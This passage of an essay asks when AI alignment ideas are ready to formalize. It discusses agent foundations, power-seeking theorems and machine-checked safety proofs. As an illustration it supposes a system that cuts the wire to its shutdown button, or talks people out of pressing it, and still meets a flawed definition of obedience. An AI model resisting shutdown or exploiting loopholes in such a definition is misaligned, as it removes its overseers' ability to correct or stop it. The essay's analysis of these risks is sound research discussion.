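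Engineering designs carry a similar risk. Thornley's agents give up some performance so that they won't use resources to influence their own shutdown. That loss is unnecessary if systems trained in the ordinary way would never have resisted shutdown.

### Why formalize before the evidence is in

Soares argues for formalizing early because otherwise "we may fail to notice holes in our reasoning". His example is Edgar Allan Poe, who claimed in 1836 that a famous chess-playing machine had to be a hoax. Poe was right about the hoax, but one of his reasons was that no machine could play chess, since each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and chess moves do not. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfect chess by searching through all the possible continuations. No computer could carry out the full search, and no machine beat the world champion until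 more than four decades later. But without the idea of searching a tree of moves, people were not ready to write a practical chess program.

By this test, people don't yet understand a problem if they couldn't solve it even with unlimited computing power. Soares also cites probability theory, which produced paradoxes for centuries until Andrey Kolmogorov and others gave it firm foundations. His examples are all successes, and he doesn't count the formal theories that led nowhere. A debate under the post shows how hard it is to judge a theory's success. Soares said that Judea Pearl's probabilistic models had replaced the improvised rules in older "expert systems". A commenter answered that they had done so in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were finally replacing expert systems in most others, though not yet in most robot controllers.

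In *2018 update: our new research directions*, Soares (2018) still described the aim as becoming less confused, but now wanted to use software and experiments too. He and Yudkowsky later felt that their alignment research had failed. That is evidence about one program, which took on some of the hardest questions in the field, and it doesn't show that prose or experiments alone would have done better.

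Wentworth makes a different argument in *Why Agent Foundations?* He wants definitions that hold up under strong optimization, because rough proxies break down. His example is a device that must not leak secrets by radio. Its designers might require zero correlation between the secret and the radio signal. Suppose the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the signal is its square. The correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows the secret is 0, and one who picks up a 1 has ruled out 0. On average, the signal reveals about 0.92 of the secret's 1.58 bits. If the designers instead require zero mutual information, an eavesdropper can learn nothing about the secret from the signal, however clever the analysis.

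Wentworth concludes that Goodhart's law is not inevitable. A commenter on the post asks whether one example can support this and suggests looking for others in which people found an effectively perfect proxy. Another limitation is that a proof of zero mutual information covers only the signals that the designers thought to include, and a physical device may use others. Soares describes a 2002 experiment in which a search algorithm had to design an oscillating circuit. Its solution used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation that left out radio would not have shown this.

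The best evidence for formalizing early may be the errors that came to light only because someone attempted a proof. Two of these errors were in ideas that would have sounded fine in prose. Turner's early theorem tied power to the probability that an agent would seek it, and the statement was precise enough for Shah and Kosoy to find fault with it. In the work on debate, an early definition of a stable argument turned out to be wrong when other researchers examined the theorem built on it.

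*Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* goes further, arguing that researchers already have the information they need about agents and only need to understand it. The history of debate is evidence against this, since people discovered obfuscated arguments when they played the debate game.

### Proofs that nobody has to understand

Formalizing used to be slow, and researchers had to spend time with their definitions to do it. AI systems can now solve major open problems in mathematics and write computer-checked proofs in languages such as Lean. A theorem about AI safety could soon take very little effort to prove, if someone can state it.

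A checker would have rejected the proof with the impossible ratio that Romer found, but it would have accepted both growth calculations, because the mistake was in the English description. A checker only checks that the conclusion follows from the definitions, so people have to judge whether the definitions fit the claim. Suppose a safety proof defines an obedient system as one that is always off one step after it receives a shutdown command. A system that cuts the wire to its shutdown button never receives a command, so it meets the definition, and Lean would accept a proof that it is obedient. Adding a rule against cutting the wire would still allow the system to talk people out of pressing the button.

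Machine-checked theorems about alignment already exist. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, for example, checked a version of a debate theorem in Lean. The check removes nearly all doubt that the result follows from its assumptions. Lean can't check whether a real argument meets those assumptions or whether the human judgments are any good.

In September 2026, 25 Fields medalists signed a declaration raising a related worry, which Terence Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They hold that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that producing true statements ever faster may damage the conditions in which new ideas develop. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He points out that mathematicians' idea of a valid proof has changed before, and that it may take "a village of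 mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, as it already does for some human proofs.

Nguyen's reply works better for famous conjectures than for AI safety. When an AI system proves a conjecture that mathematicians have studied for a century, they already know what the statement means, and they can work through the proof later. A theorem that a system is "corrigible" under a new definition is useless, and possibly dangerous, until someone understands what the definition allows.

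The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has begun to test directly whether authors understand their papers. According to *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding either the problem or the reasons for studying it. The 2027 conference therefore limits authors to five submissions each, makes submissions public under the authors' names and requires a video talk of 20 to 30 minutes. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help prepare the slides, but one of the authors must give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. The organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and the public list shows 1,665.

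*The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, welcomes the video as a check that at least one author understands the paper, but warns that it could hurt people who aren't native speakers of English. A talk about the proof of an AI safety theorem would also miss the main risk. Asking the authors for the worst system that still meets their definition would be more useful. AI systems could help, since finding a loophole such as the cut wire is a search problem. If a determined search finds no loophole, the definition comes closer to what Wentworth wants.

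### Signs that a question is ready

Early formalization is more promising when people already agree about clear cases. Nearly everyone would say that a system that cuts the wire to its button is disobedient, so they can recognize a bad definition of obedience. They agree much less about whether an agent that prefers the hub to shutdown is seeking power.

It also helps if each important symbol stands for something people could measure at least roughly. Romer's question about the retiree is a quick test. Hubinger's model of scheming fails it, because the model counts bits that nobody can yet measure in a real network.

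Wentworth suggests looking for a definition that keeps turning up in different places. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church defined computation in very different ways, yet their definitions cover exactly the same functions. Turner's and Tarsney's definitions of power haven't converged in this way. Turner's average gives every state a number, while Tarsney's definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked. Wentworth's stricter "real acid test" requires showing, by proof and by experiment, that systems that meet the definition also have the other properties people expect of the concept. The definition of obedience that allows a cut wire fails this test.

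Before starting on a proof, researchers can ask their critics whether the theorem would change their minds. Ngo would have said no, because no theorem about optimal policies could have answered his objection to studying them. If the critics say yes, the theorem is worth more effort.

Even then, it makes sense to start with the smallest version. Krugman needed only three pages, two equations and a diagram for the argument about factories, and he thinks someone could have written them in 1955. Turner's example with a hub and 24 arrangements of rewards is even shorter. Thorstad's Dreamland objection needs only that example and a few extra states, so a critic could have raised it against a page of arithmetic, before anyone proved the general theorem.
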